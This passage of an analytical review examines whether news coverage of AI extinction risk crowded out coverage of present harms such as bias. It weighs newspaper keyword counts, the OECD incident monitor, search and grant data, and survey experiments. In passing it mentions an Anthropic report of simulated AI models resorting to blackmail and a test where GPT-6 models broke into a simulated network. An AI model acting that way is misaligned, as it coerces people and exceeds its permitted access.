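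Critics who say that extinction stories displaced stories about bias mean stories like those of the mortgage applicants and the wrongful arrest. The domain's total also includes stories like that of the founding fathers, so it could rise even while coverage of the critics' subject fell. The effect is probably modest in this sample. Right-leaning outlets published only about 170 of the 1,616 American articles on discrimination and toxicity, so leaving them all out would lower the domain's share of all American articles about harm from 20.2 percent to about 18 percent.

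## The Wall Street Journal to 2025 and four world regions since 2022

Both counts by Allaham and colleagues end in October 2024, and few researchers have counted later coverage. *Method, Mind, and Morality*, published in August 2026, still describes large-scale research on AI discourse as a relatively small field. One study of the Wall Street Journal runs to December 2025. Another, which compares newspapers in North America, China, India and the Middle East, was published in October 2026, but its articles end in September 2024. They measure how fast coverage of AI risk grew in one newspaper and how often AI stories carry a warning. Neither separates catastrophic risk from present harms, so they can't update the 7.24 percent from the 27-country study.

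### Growth in the Wall Street Journal

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market*, Yanhui Shen tested whether stocks that respond to news about AI risk earn different returns from other stocks. Shen built a daily measure of this news from the Wall Street Journal's archive of 387,051 articles from 2016 to 2025. An article counted as AI-risk news if it contained at least one of 33 AI terms, such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "deepfake", and at least one of 139 words for risk and uncertainty, including forms of "threat", "fear", "crisis" and "doubt".

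In all, 7,787 articles passed, or 2 percent. Their share of everything the Journal published rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, and the increase was particularly sharp after 2022. If the newspaper published the same number of articles every year, its AI-risk articles would have risen from about 120 to nearly 3,000 a year.

Many of these articles are not about AI risk, because the two terms can appear in the same article without being connected. One article that passed was about Harvard's endowment and mentioned government threats to universities and, separately, the beneficial use of AI. Such matches are probably common in a business newspaper, where "risk", "fear" and "uncertainty" often describe investments. For example, a report that investors fear a weak quarter at the chipmaker Nvidia would also pass.

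To check for this problem, Shen first used a program to sort the articles into 18 topics by finding words that tend to occur together. An article could belong partly to several topics. Shen then reviewed the 20 most typical articles in each topic, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a second reviewer. An article qualified if its title identified a harm from AI or at least one full paragraph explained one. For example, a story about the Hollywood strikes qualified because it had a paragraph on AI replacing writers and copying actors' likenesses.

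Only 165 of the 360 reviewed articles (46 percent) qualified. At that rate, about 3.5 percent of the Journal's articles in 2025 discussed a harm from AI, not 7.7 percent. This estimate is rough because Shen picked the most typical articles in each topic rather than a random sample. Shen dropped the four topics with the fewest qualifying articles from the rest of the analysis, but the yearly shares still include every article that passed the keyword test.

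The 25-fold rise is in the share of all Journal articles, on any subject, that mentioned AI with a risk word. The paper doesn't report how many mentioned AI without one, so the rise doesn't show that the Journal's AI coverage focused more on risk. If AI coverage as a whole also grew 25-fold, the proportion of it that mentioned risk stayed the same.

### Why the Journal study has no figure for catastrophe

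Shen divided the coverage by type using the MIT AI Risk Repository's seven domains, as Allaham and colleagues had. But while they had GPT-4o label each harm in each article, Shen labelled whole topics. Shen used a language model to turn each topic's 50 most typical words into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and did the same for the definition of each MIT subdomain. Shen then measured how similar each topic's list was to each subdomain's, subtracted the similarity that random words from the same newspaper would produce, and set all but the strongest matches to zero.

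The table shows seven of the 18 topics.

| Typical words in the topic | Reviewed articles about a harm from AI | MIT domains |
|---|---|---|
| google, human, model, chatgpt, researcher | 18 of 20 | Malicious use 71%, privacy and security 29% |
| trump, tiktok, election, policy | 11 of 20 | Misinformation 36%, socioeconomic and environmental 34%, malicious use 30% |
| job, store, robot, music, automation | 15 of 20 | Socioeconomic and environmental 100% |
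| data center, power, drug, patient | 14 of 20 | Socioeconomic and environmental 100% |
| chip, billion, nvidia, openai, revenue | 10 of 20 | Socioeconomic and environmental 100% |
| student, school, fund, university | 5 of 20 | Malicious use 100% |
| analyst, market, share, growth | 0 of 20 | Dropped |

No topic counted toward "AI system safety, failures and limitations", the domain that includes loss of control, although that domain accounted for a fifth of American articles about harm in the six-country study. The Journal did cover extinction, since one of Shen's example headlines is "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". Such articles probably fell into the first topic in the table and so counted as malicious use and privacy.

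Discrimination and toxicity also received zero, so if the study showed that the Journal ignored extinction, it would also show that the Journal ignored bias. The program probably absorbed both subjects into larger topics.

Even when a domain has a score, the score can be misleading. All school and university news counts as malicious use, perhaps because the MIT definition of fraud mentions plagiarism in education. The misinformation score comes only from the topic on elections and policy. Its peaks coincide with news such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI, and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. Some articles about how governments should respond to catastrophic risk could therefore have raised the misinformation score.

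Misinformation was also the only domain with a reliable link to stock returns. After standard adjustments, stocks that did well when the misinformation score rose unexpectedly later earned about half a percent a month more than those that did badly. Shen attributes this mainly to clearer AI policy, which has little to do with how much false information was circulating.

The scores are more useful for tracking what the Journal covered within the broad domains. Shen added up how strongly each day's articles matched each domain, so a score rises when there are more articles or when they fit the domain better. After late 2022, the scores for all four scored domains moved more sharply or more often. The highest peaks for socioeconomic and environmental harm came in 2024 and 2025, with stories about data centres' electricity and water use, their carbon emissions and the few permanent jobs they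 create. Environmental harm was a minor subject in the 27-country study, but its share may have grown since October 2024, at least in this newspaper.

A business newspaper is also likely to give more space to topics that its readers, investors and managers, need to know about, such as energy costs, hacking, layoffs and new rules. Ten of the 14 topics that Shen kept contribute to the socioeconomic and environmental domain. A general newspaper might give more space to wrongful arrests or to a scientist's fear of extinction. So the Journal's yearly shares are good evidence of growth at one influential paper, but weak evidence of how the press as a whole divided its attention.

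### What lesson a story teaches

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) studied the lesson each article conveys in a sample from 12 English-language news organisations, including the New York Times, China Daily, the Times of India and Al Jazeera. Of the 12,924 articles the paper describes as being about AI, 8,924 are mainly about AI. The other 4,000 are mainly about something else and serve as a comparison. The Wall Street Journal supplied 39 percent of the North American AI articles, so the two studies partly overlap.

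GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each read every article and wrote its moral in one sentence, then reduced that to one to three keywords. For example, given a hypothetical article about a hospital whose software failed to flag patients with serious infections, a model might write "Hospitals should test AI carefully before relying on it" and choose the keywords "caution" and "responsibility".

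Piper and Pearman count a moral as cautionary if at least one of its keywords is on a list of 13 that includes "caution", "responsibility", "risk", "safety", "privacy", "fairness" and "trust". A second list, with words such as "progress", "growth" and "opportunity", identifies stories about innovation, and a story can be in both groups. An interview with a scientist who fears extinction could easily produce the same two keywords as the hospital story, so the method can't separate catastrophic risk from present harms.

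The percentages in the table are estimates calculated from the coefficients of Piper and Pearman's statistical model, averaged over the eight versions of the instructions they used.

| Region | AI articles | Cautionary, GPT-4o | Cautionary, Gemini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2,832 | 49% | 67% | 58% |
| Middle East | 1,239 | 38% | 56% | 47% |
| India | 3,167 | 33% | 51% | 42% |
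| China | 1,686 | 31% | 48% | 39% |

Piper and Pearman report a gap of 15.1 percentage points between North America and the other regions. The two models' figures for the same articles differ by more than that, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage. In a sample of 100 articles, human readers judged at least 82 percent of each model's keywords moderately relevant or better, but this is a lenient test because several different keywords could be relevant to the same article.

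#### What the caution was about

The keywords that most distinguish North American stories from the rest are "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias". They fit stories about companies' conduct and unfair software better than stories about extinction. This is weak evidence, because a keyword can be distinctive without being common, and a model would probably give even an extinction story keywords like "caution" or "responsibility". Of the five, only "risk" is on the cautionary list, so a story whose keywords were "greed" and "exploitation" would not count as cautionary.

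The breakdown by industry also suggests that much of the criticism concerned present uses of AI. In North America, stories involving politics were the most negative, followed by those about media, entertainment and law. Stories about health care, computer chips, retail and finance were generally more positive. No industry category is specific to extinction risk, although articles about proposed laws to prevent it might count under politics.

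#### Whether North American news is negative about everything

North American newspapers may simply be more negative about most subjects. Piper and Pearman estimate that 33.1 percent of these newspapers' AI articles were negative, compared with about 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. The comparison articles from North America were even more negative, at 40.8 percent, against 15 to 25 percent elsewhere. When the researchers compared AI articles with the same sentiment, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0. They conclude that general negativity is associated with most of the difference.

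The published instructions for the models make this conclusion less secure. The models classified whether a story presented AI positively, negatively or neutrally, not whether the story itself was negative. If they received these instructions for every article, the adjustment compares articles that are equally critical of AI, which would very likely make their morals more alike. Ratings of the comparison articles would also be a doubtful measure of general negativity, because AI is at most a side issue in them.

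#### Morals and mentions

A count of morals can give a very different result from a count of mentions. Suppose a long profile of an AI company includes one sentence about extinction, but its conclusion is that the company's products will transform medicine. Allaham and colleagues' method could add the article to the total for existential risk, while its moral would probably be about progress. An article about a new privacy law may report no harm and still have a cautionary moral. So may a story about a bank that uses AI to catch fraud, if a model assigns "security" as a keyword.

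A story's moral is closer to its main point than a mention is, so recording the moral partly makes up for the lack of data on prominence in most counts. But it loses detail that a count of mentions keeps, because a feature on bias, lost jobs and extinction may be reduced to the keyword "caution". Piper and Pearman have released their dataset, so another researcher could classify the same articles by risk and find out whether extinction was more often the main point or a passing remark.

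Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, also group extinction with another subject. They collected 836 English-language articles from October 2019 to July 2024 and 826 Spanish-language articles from December 2020 to July 2024, taking no more than about 100 from each outlet. A program found 20 topics in each language, and the researchers combined these into six narratives. One, "AI versus human", includes both warnings of extinction and articles about whether a computer can be creative or match the human brain. It was similarly prominent in the two languages. Lost jobs and labour conflicts were more prominent in Spanish, and surveillance in English. A figure for "AI versus human" would greatly overstate coverage of catastrophe, much as the MIT safety domain does.

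### Counts of incidents in the news

Databases of AI incidents have more recent data. The largest well-known one is the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the monitor takes groups of news articles about the same event and uses language models to sort the events into incidents (which have caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly cause harm) and unrelated news. When that paper appeared in April, the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By early December 2026, it listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards in total.

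Incidents have increased in number but not as a share of AI news. In a January talk, the OECD (2026) described them as a stable share of all AI-related events, and according to the monitor's website, the share has now fallen. Much of the Journal's 25-fold rise therefore probably came from the general growth of AI news, although the OECD counts events in media around the world and Shen counted articles in one newspaper.

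Dividing the database into incidents and hazards separates harms that have happened from those that might, but it does not isolate extinction or loss of control. The hazards dated 1 December include a warning by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could wipe up to $500 trillion off the value of the world's assets, and a British regulator's warning to banks about encryption. They also include a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit, listed partly because it might create space debris. A test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network counts as an incident, in the same entry as real cyberattacks on the Canadian government.

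OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the events into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that the share of coverage grew over time for some themes, shrank for some, and rose and fell for others.

In January 2026, TIME reported a similar shift among present harms. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while there were more reports of harm from people's conversations with chatbots, including what the magazine calls "ChatGPT psychosis". Reports of malicious use, mainly scams and disinformation, grew most, to eight times their 2022 number. Since 2023, deepfake videos have been involved in more incidents than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

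Scams, deepfakes and harmful chatbots gained attention as reports of discrimination fell, and they are at least as likely as catastrophic risk to have displaced those reports. There may also have been fewer cases of discrimination to report. The figures for false information again depend on the categories, because misinformation fell while deliberate disinformation contributed to the fastest-growing group.

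## Did attention to present harms fall in 2023?

Most counts of AI articles combine 2023 with other years, so they can't show whether present harms lost attention when catastrophic risk gained it that spring. *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), which Erich Grunewald posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2023, uses other kinds of data to address the question. Grunewald complained that people on both sides had made confident claims without checking. Swoboda and colleagues, who relied on the analysis, called its evidence "suggestive".

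Grunewald works in AI governance and describes that work as closer to people focused on existential risk than to those focused on present harms. However, the post includes some evidence against its conclusion.

Grunewald dates the surge in attention to existential risk from the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to the extinction statement on 30 May. Between those dates, the pause letter was published and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google. Grunewald examined searches, social media followers, grants, policy and a parallel with environmentalism. Grunewald considered each piece of evidence weak on its own but found them compelling together, though not proof.

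### Google searches

Grunewald tracked Google searches for four subjects, five critics and five organisations concerned with present harms. Average interest in 11 of the 14 was higher after the surge than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the surge.

To separate the effect of existential risk from the general boom in interest in AI, Grunewald applied a simple statistical model to data from January 2022 onwards. Grunewald assumed that searches for a topic such as algorithmic bias depend on interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally, and other influences unrelated to either. The table gives half of the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much each series normally varies.

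| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | Clearly different from zero? | Change after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | No | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | Yes | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | Yes | +1.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | No | −0.5 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | Yes | −0.1 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | No | +0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | Yes | +0.3 |

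Grunewald concluded that existential risk had not reduced interest in present harms, with the possible exception of copyright. The results are a little less favourable, because the estimate for "AI ethics" is also negative. The effect is small, but its margin of error excludes zero. The two clearly positive estimates are for a critic, Bender, and a campaign group. People following the dispute over the pause letter may have looked up Bender without reading anything about biased software.

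Copyright searches rose more than any others, yet the model estimates that they would have risen further without interest in existential risk. Grunewald puts little weight on this result, because people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

Grunewald admits that the model is inaccurate, since other events probably influenced both kinds of search. For example, a televised hearing on extinction and copyright could increase both, making it seem that each increased the other. As a check, Grunewald confirmed that, in the model, interest in existential risk raises searches for most of the well-known people who warn about it. But the estimate for Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Time magazine article that March called for AI development to be shut down, is only 0.1, a quarter of the estimate for Bender, which makes it doubtful that the model measures the effect well.

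### Followers and grants

Critics concerned with present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the surge as before it. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers around that time or soon after. Some of the new followers may have come for the critics' attacks on extinction warnings rather than for their work on discrimination or surveillance.

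Twitter activity is also an unreliable guide to press coverage. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* reports that tweets about climate change became less common during the pandemic, even though traditional media covered the subject more in 2021.

In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The foundation's support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but didn't say over what period.

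Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect priorities from before the surge. Grunewald accepts this and argues only that the worst and most immediate loss of funding did not happen.

### Laws and the British summit

For evidence on policy, Grunewald relies mainly on the attention to present harms in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on subjects including workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Introducing a bill takes much less effort than passing one, so the bills are better evidence of interest than of action.

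At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald counts this as some evidence of crowding out, but weaker than the opposing evidence from the executive order, because an international meeting is a natural place to discuss global dangers. The organisers gave a similar reason, saying that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

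That explanation is reasonable, but limited space may also account for the difference. An executive order can always have another section, while a summit with four roundtables would have to replace one or run longer to add one on extinction.

### The parallel with environmentalism

Some people accuse climate campaigners of distracting from other environmental problems, as Grunewald suspected, though people who reject the distraction argument sometimes say that nobody makes this accusation about overfishing or the loss of birds. In *Paving the way or crowding out*, Boscarino (2015) quotes complaints that climate change had pushed biodiversity, air pollution and food production off the agenda, then tests the charge on eight large American environmental groups.

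Boscarino counted the issues listed on each group's website between 1998 and 2013 and expected to find fewer after the group made climate change a priority. The number rose significantly at five groups and did not change significantly at the other three.

Spending on a cause can grow even as its share of the budget shrinks, as the Environmental Defense Fund's accounts show. In the 1990s the group spent $6.1 million of its $18.7 million programme budget on climate change. By 2013 it was spending more than $47 million of $101 million. The share for everything else fell from two-thirds to just over half, but the amount more than quadrupled, from $12.6 million to about $54 million, without adjusting for inflation.

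Counting the issues that environmental groups work on can miss changes in the work itself. By 2013 the Natural Resources Defense Council was bringing climate change into five of its six other priority campaigns, including those on water and oceans, so an issue could stay on the list while the work on it shifted towards climate. Environmental groups could also raise new money from foundations that wanted to pay for climate work, but few newspapers can hire reporters that way when a new subject becomes popular.

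### Fixed and growing totals

In Zhu's zero-sum theory, total attention is fixed, so one concern can gain only what others lose. Evening news bulletins come close to this because they normally last half an hour. On the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, NBC covered no other story, CBS covered one other and ABC four, according to Eisensee and Strömberg. But bulletins can run longer. The networks abandoned their half-hour format on 11 September 2001, so Eisensee and Strömberg had to leave that day out of their data.

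Grunewald found only one critical essay that explained how distraction might work, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. It argues that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. However, it warns that a focus on AI extinction would distract from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, rather than from AI's present harms. Grunewald replied that finite attention does not force a trade-off between two concerns about AI, because the attention could come from subjects unrelated to AI, or interest in one danger of a technology could lead people to its other dangers.

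The total for AI news was certainly not fixed in 2023. On the 18 popular websites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, it grew more than sixfold after ChatGPT. Coverage of both kinds of risk could therefore rise together, even if one held the other back. A displacement rate measures by how much:

displacement rate = (expected present-harm articles − actual present-harm articles) ÷ extra catastrophe articles

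In an invented example, newspapers publish 300 articles a month on present harms before a surge and 450 during it, while the surge adds 100 articles on catastrophe. The rate at which catastrophe articles displace present-harm articles depends on how many present-harm articles the newspapers would have published without the surge.

| Expected without the surge | Actual | Displacement rate | Meaning |
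|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 0.5 | Two catastrophe articles displaced one on present harms |
| 450 | 450 | 0 | No effect |
| 430 | 450 | −0.2 | Five catastrophe articles brought one more on present harms |

Present-harm coverage rises by half in every row. Most of Grunewald's evidence consists of such rises, which count against a fixed total but can't distinguish between the rows. Grunewald acknowledges that existential risk might have reduced search interest in a subject while something else raised it by more. Only the statistical model tries to estimate the expected number, and it is the weakest part of the analysis.

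Research on the pandemic suggests that the amount of coverage one subject takes from another depends on how closely the two are connected. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) examined 82,000 news articles from December 2019 to August 2020. When COVID-19 got more coverage, climate change and terrorism tended to get less, while the economy and unemployment got more. The later journal article, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), concluded that attention to threats may be finite but found little sign that worry is.

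The COVID-19 pandemic put people out of work, which gave reporters more unemployment to write about, and coverage of the two rose together. Warnings about extinction don't make software more biased, so there is less reason to expect coverage of extinction and biased software to rise together, although both are AI stories.

### What the commenters disputed

No commenter on Grunewald's post challenged its data or pointed out that searches, followers and grants are not news articles. Most of the forum's readers probably agreed with the conclusion already, so the lack of objections is weak evidence that the post is right. One reader, Daniel Friedrich, had separately looked at web searches and the European Union's AI Act and reached the same conclusion.

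The sharpest disagreement was about the critics' motives, which have no bearing on whether present harms lost attention. Grunewald had concluded that the argument over distraction was itself a distraction, because it would disappear if the two sides agreed on how large each risk was. Ryan Carey objected that this missed the main motive of some prominent critics, who in Carey's view see AI as a tool of oppression and are not interested in a danger that could kill everyone equally. The commenter freedomandutility answered that the same people would support action against nuclear war and extreme climate change. Carey thought their view of climate change was political too. Friedrich found Carey's account "extremely unnatural" and thought it more likely that human extinction from AI strikes people as weird and that they remember earlier panics about new technology.

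Ryan Greenblatt's objection that AI could take control without killing everyone matters more for anyone counting articles, because it is another reason not to rely on a search for "extinction".

### A test with daily counts

Researchers could estimate the displacement rate for news by counting articles each day around a sudden burst of extinction coverage. Similar work has been done on a large scale: Fetzer and Garg (2025) used 135 million articles from 466 news sources to measure how coverage changed after natural disasters.

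Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020) provide a closer model in *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion*. They counted daily coverage of Robert Mueller's investigation into Russian interference in the New York Times and on ABC News during President Trump's first two years in office. When Trump tweeted more about China, jobs and immigration, coverage of the investigation tended to be lower the next day. The pattern disappeared when they replaced the investigation with subjects that posed no political risk to Trump, such as Brexit. They cautioned that the data could not establish the cause beyond doubt.

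For AI, the extinction statement of 30 May 2023 would be a better event to study than the pause letter, which came out only eight days after GPT-4. The test could work like this:

1. Choose a fixed set of outlets and count, for each day from several weeks before the statement to several weeks after, the articles that mention only catastrophe, only present harms, or both.
2. Count articles on a comparison subject that the statement should not affect, such as drug prices.
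3. Use the change in the comparison subject to estimate how many present-harm articles the outlets would have published without the statement.
4. Divide the shortfall by the number of extra catastrophe articles.
5. Repeat the calculation for ordinary dates, to see how often a shortfall of that size appears by chance, and for other surges.

In an invented example, present-harm articles fall from 40 a day to 34, while articles on drug prices fall by 5 percent because of a holiday. The same 5 percent fall would have left 38 present-harm articles a day, four more than were published. If the statement added 20 catastrophe articles a day, the displacement rate is 4/20, or 0.2.

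The hardest choice is which subject to use for comparison. Coverage of drug prices is affected by the same holidays and busy news days, but would not reflect a boom in AI news. Coverage of chipmakers' earnings would, but the same reporters may write it, so extinction stories could displace it too.

Articles that mention both kinds of risk need a separate count because many reports on the statement probably quoted critics who raised bias or misinformation. Including those reports in the present-harm total could hide a fall in original reporting on present harms.

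The time of year also matters. Eisensee and Strömberg found that May and June were exceptionally quiet months on American network news. If 2023 was similar, the statement had little other news to compete with, and a displacement rate near zero in June would not rule out a higher rate in a busy autumn.

Editors may also hold a story for a week and then run it, so the researchers would have to add up the shortfall over the whole period. Even then they would miss some losses. If a reporter spent that June covering extinction risk and never began an investigation into hiring software, the missing article might have been due the following spring.

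## Do extinction headlines make readers care less about present harms?

Grunewald had no reliable way to estimate how people would have behaved in 2023 if nobody had been talking about extinction. Researchers can get such an estimate from an experiment in which they choose at random who reads about extinction. The two groups should be alike in other ways, so a later difference in their opinions is probably due to the reading.

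Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, used this method to test the distraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is about readers' opinions, so it could be false even if extinction stories did take news space from other stories.

### Five headlines and a set of ratings

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody could take part in more than one experiment.

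| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 February | 21 May | 13 June |
| Participants | 3,000 Americans | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | 4,800 Americans |
| Main ratings | Capability | Likelihood, impact | Capability, likelihood, impact |
| Statements each person rated | One per category, chosen at random | One per category, chosen at random | All |

In each study, three groups saw five headlines with a short opening text under each. The first group's headlines were about existential risk, the second's about immediate risks, and the third's about AI's benefits. A fourth group saw no headlines and served as the comparison.

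ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in style. This makes the comparison cleaner but removes the sensational tone that some critics object to. If that tone is mainly what distracts readers from present harms, the comparison would understate the effect.

Participants then rated statements in three categories: existential risks, immediate risks, and benefits. The capability question asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that people's answers might mix up how probable a harm was with how serious it was, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 used all three questions, partly to check whether the earlier results held up.

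None of these questions asks how worried a person is. Hoes and Gilardi treat the ratings as measures of concern, which is reasonable, but someone can believe that biased software is common and harmful yet rarely think about it.

### What the headlines changed

The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read the existential-risk headlines and the comparison group. A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four P values would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The adjusted P values correct for this. The ranges are approximate 95 percent margins of error, calculated here from the unadjusted P values. Where the published P value rounds to 0.00, the table gives the widest range consistent with it.

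| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference in points | Approximate range | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
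| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was small. The average rating rose by 0.25 on a five-point scale, the same as if a quarter of the readers had moved up one point and the rest hadn't moved.

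Six of the seven differences in ratings for immediate risks are positive, whereas the ratings should have fallen if extinction headlines distracted people. The only difference that clearly survives the adjustment is a rise in Study 1. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, concluded in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that reading about existential risk "seems to clearly increase" concern about immediate risks. That conclusion is stronger than the results support, because the rises in Study 3 were smaller and could be due to chance after the adjustment.

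The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought the immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The difference was 0.42 points out of 10, and the adjusted P value narrowly misses the threshold for significance. One possible reason is that an unfair hiring decision looks minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The same people rated immediate harms as more likely, though this result is weaker after the adjustment.

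Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. The gap between the two results is wider than chance would usually produce, but the studies differed in ways that could matter. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each person rated only one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Hoes and Gilardi call the evidence on impact mixed and say they found no consistent sign of distraction. Their paper's title makes the stronger claim that existential risk narratives "do not distract".

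Study 3 limits how large any distraction could have been. Its margins of error exclude a fall of more than about 0.2 points in any of the three ratings of immediate risks. That is small on a ten-point scale, but the headlines raised the rating for existential risk by only 0.31 points on the same kind of scale. So a loss of concern about present harms more than half as large as the gain in concern about catastrophe could have gone undetected.

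### Which risk people thought was greater

In all four groups of Study 3, participants rated immediate risks higher than existential ones on capability and likelihood, and about the same on impact. Hoes and Gilardi say participants found ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses most pressing. But their main results combine these harms into one rating, so they can't show whether extinction headlines lowered concern about one harm and raised it about another.

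It is less clear that people were more concerned about immediate risks, because concern depends on more than likelihood. Mowshowitz points out that rating extinction as less likely than harms that are already happening doesn't mean being indifferent to it. A person might think a house fire is much less likely than a burst pipe and still worry more about the fire.

The gap is smaller in polls that measure concern directly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. The paper puts concern about losing control of AI at around 60 percent in various polls. The questions and samples differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the risks. But they suggest that immediate risks had a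 large lead in the experiments largely because researchers asked participants what is likely.

### Whether the scale could hide a fall

Many people choose the top of a rating scale when asked about a serious problem. If concern about immediate harms was already near the maximum, the ratings might not have shown a change.

However, a ceiling mostly hides rises in concern, and the distraction hypothesis predicts a fall. A ceiling can hide part of a fall if some people's concern is above the top of the scale. Suppose that on a 10-point scale, 40 of 100 people answer 10 but would answer 12 if they could, and the other 60 answer 7. The average is 8.2. If extinction headlines lower everyone's concern by one point, the 40 still answer 10 and the 60 answer 6, so the average falls by only 0.6 points, to 7.6.

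A ceiling on the rating scale could make distraction look smaller, but it would hide distraction completely only if nearly everyone's views were above the scale's maximum. That is unlikely, because the capability rating for immediate risks rose in Study 1, so it had some room to increase, and the impact rating fell in Study 2, so that scale could register a decline.

### Five headlines and months of news

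Participants read five headlines and answered questions right afterwards. Someone who followed the news in 2023 might have come across extinction risk every week for months. Repetition could build up an effect too small to detect after one reading, or people could get used to the warnings and stop reacting.

The experiments also began eight months after the extinction statement, so many people in the comparison group had probably already heard the argument. If the coverage in 2023 had already made readers less concerned about bias, both groups would have started from that lower level, and five more headlines might have had little further effect. An experiment in early 2023 would have avoided this problem.

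Another difference is that the experiments compared reading extinction headlines with reading nothing, while in a newspaper with limited space, those headlines may replace a story about biased software and whatever concern it would have caused. A better comparison for newspapers is between people who read about existential risk and people who read about immediate risks. Mowshowitz reads the published chart as showing that the first group was at least as concerned about immediate risks as the second. If so, replacing headlines about immediate risks with headlines about existential risk did little to reduce concern about immediate risks, at least among people who already knew that these harms existed. Replacing a headline about a harm nobody has heard of might reduce concern more.

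Longer readings can have larger effects. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check that a single session could change opinions at all, they gave another 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article on Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

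Hou and colleagues compared the readers' earlier and later answers using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one explanation than another. Readers became more negative about AI's effect on society, and the data fit a change in opinion about 147,000 times better than no change. They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37 in favor of a change. On whether AI will replace human workers, the data fit no change seven times better than a change.

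The result on workers is the closest of these to a test of distraction, and it shows no decline. But Hou and colleagues asked whether AI would match or replace people such as doctors and teachers, and whether participants would prefer AI to those people, not whether they worried about lost jobs. The packet also mentioned present harms, including false information online and an offensive Microsoft chatbot, so the readers were not thinking only about catastrophe. The researchers compared these readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers, so some of the change could have come from answering a survey twice.

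### Making people choose

Someone filling in a rating scale can give every harm a 10, but donating money, signing a petition or picking an article to read involves a choice. Extinction headlines could lead readers to favor extinction risk over AI bias when making those choices, even if their rating for bias stays the same.

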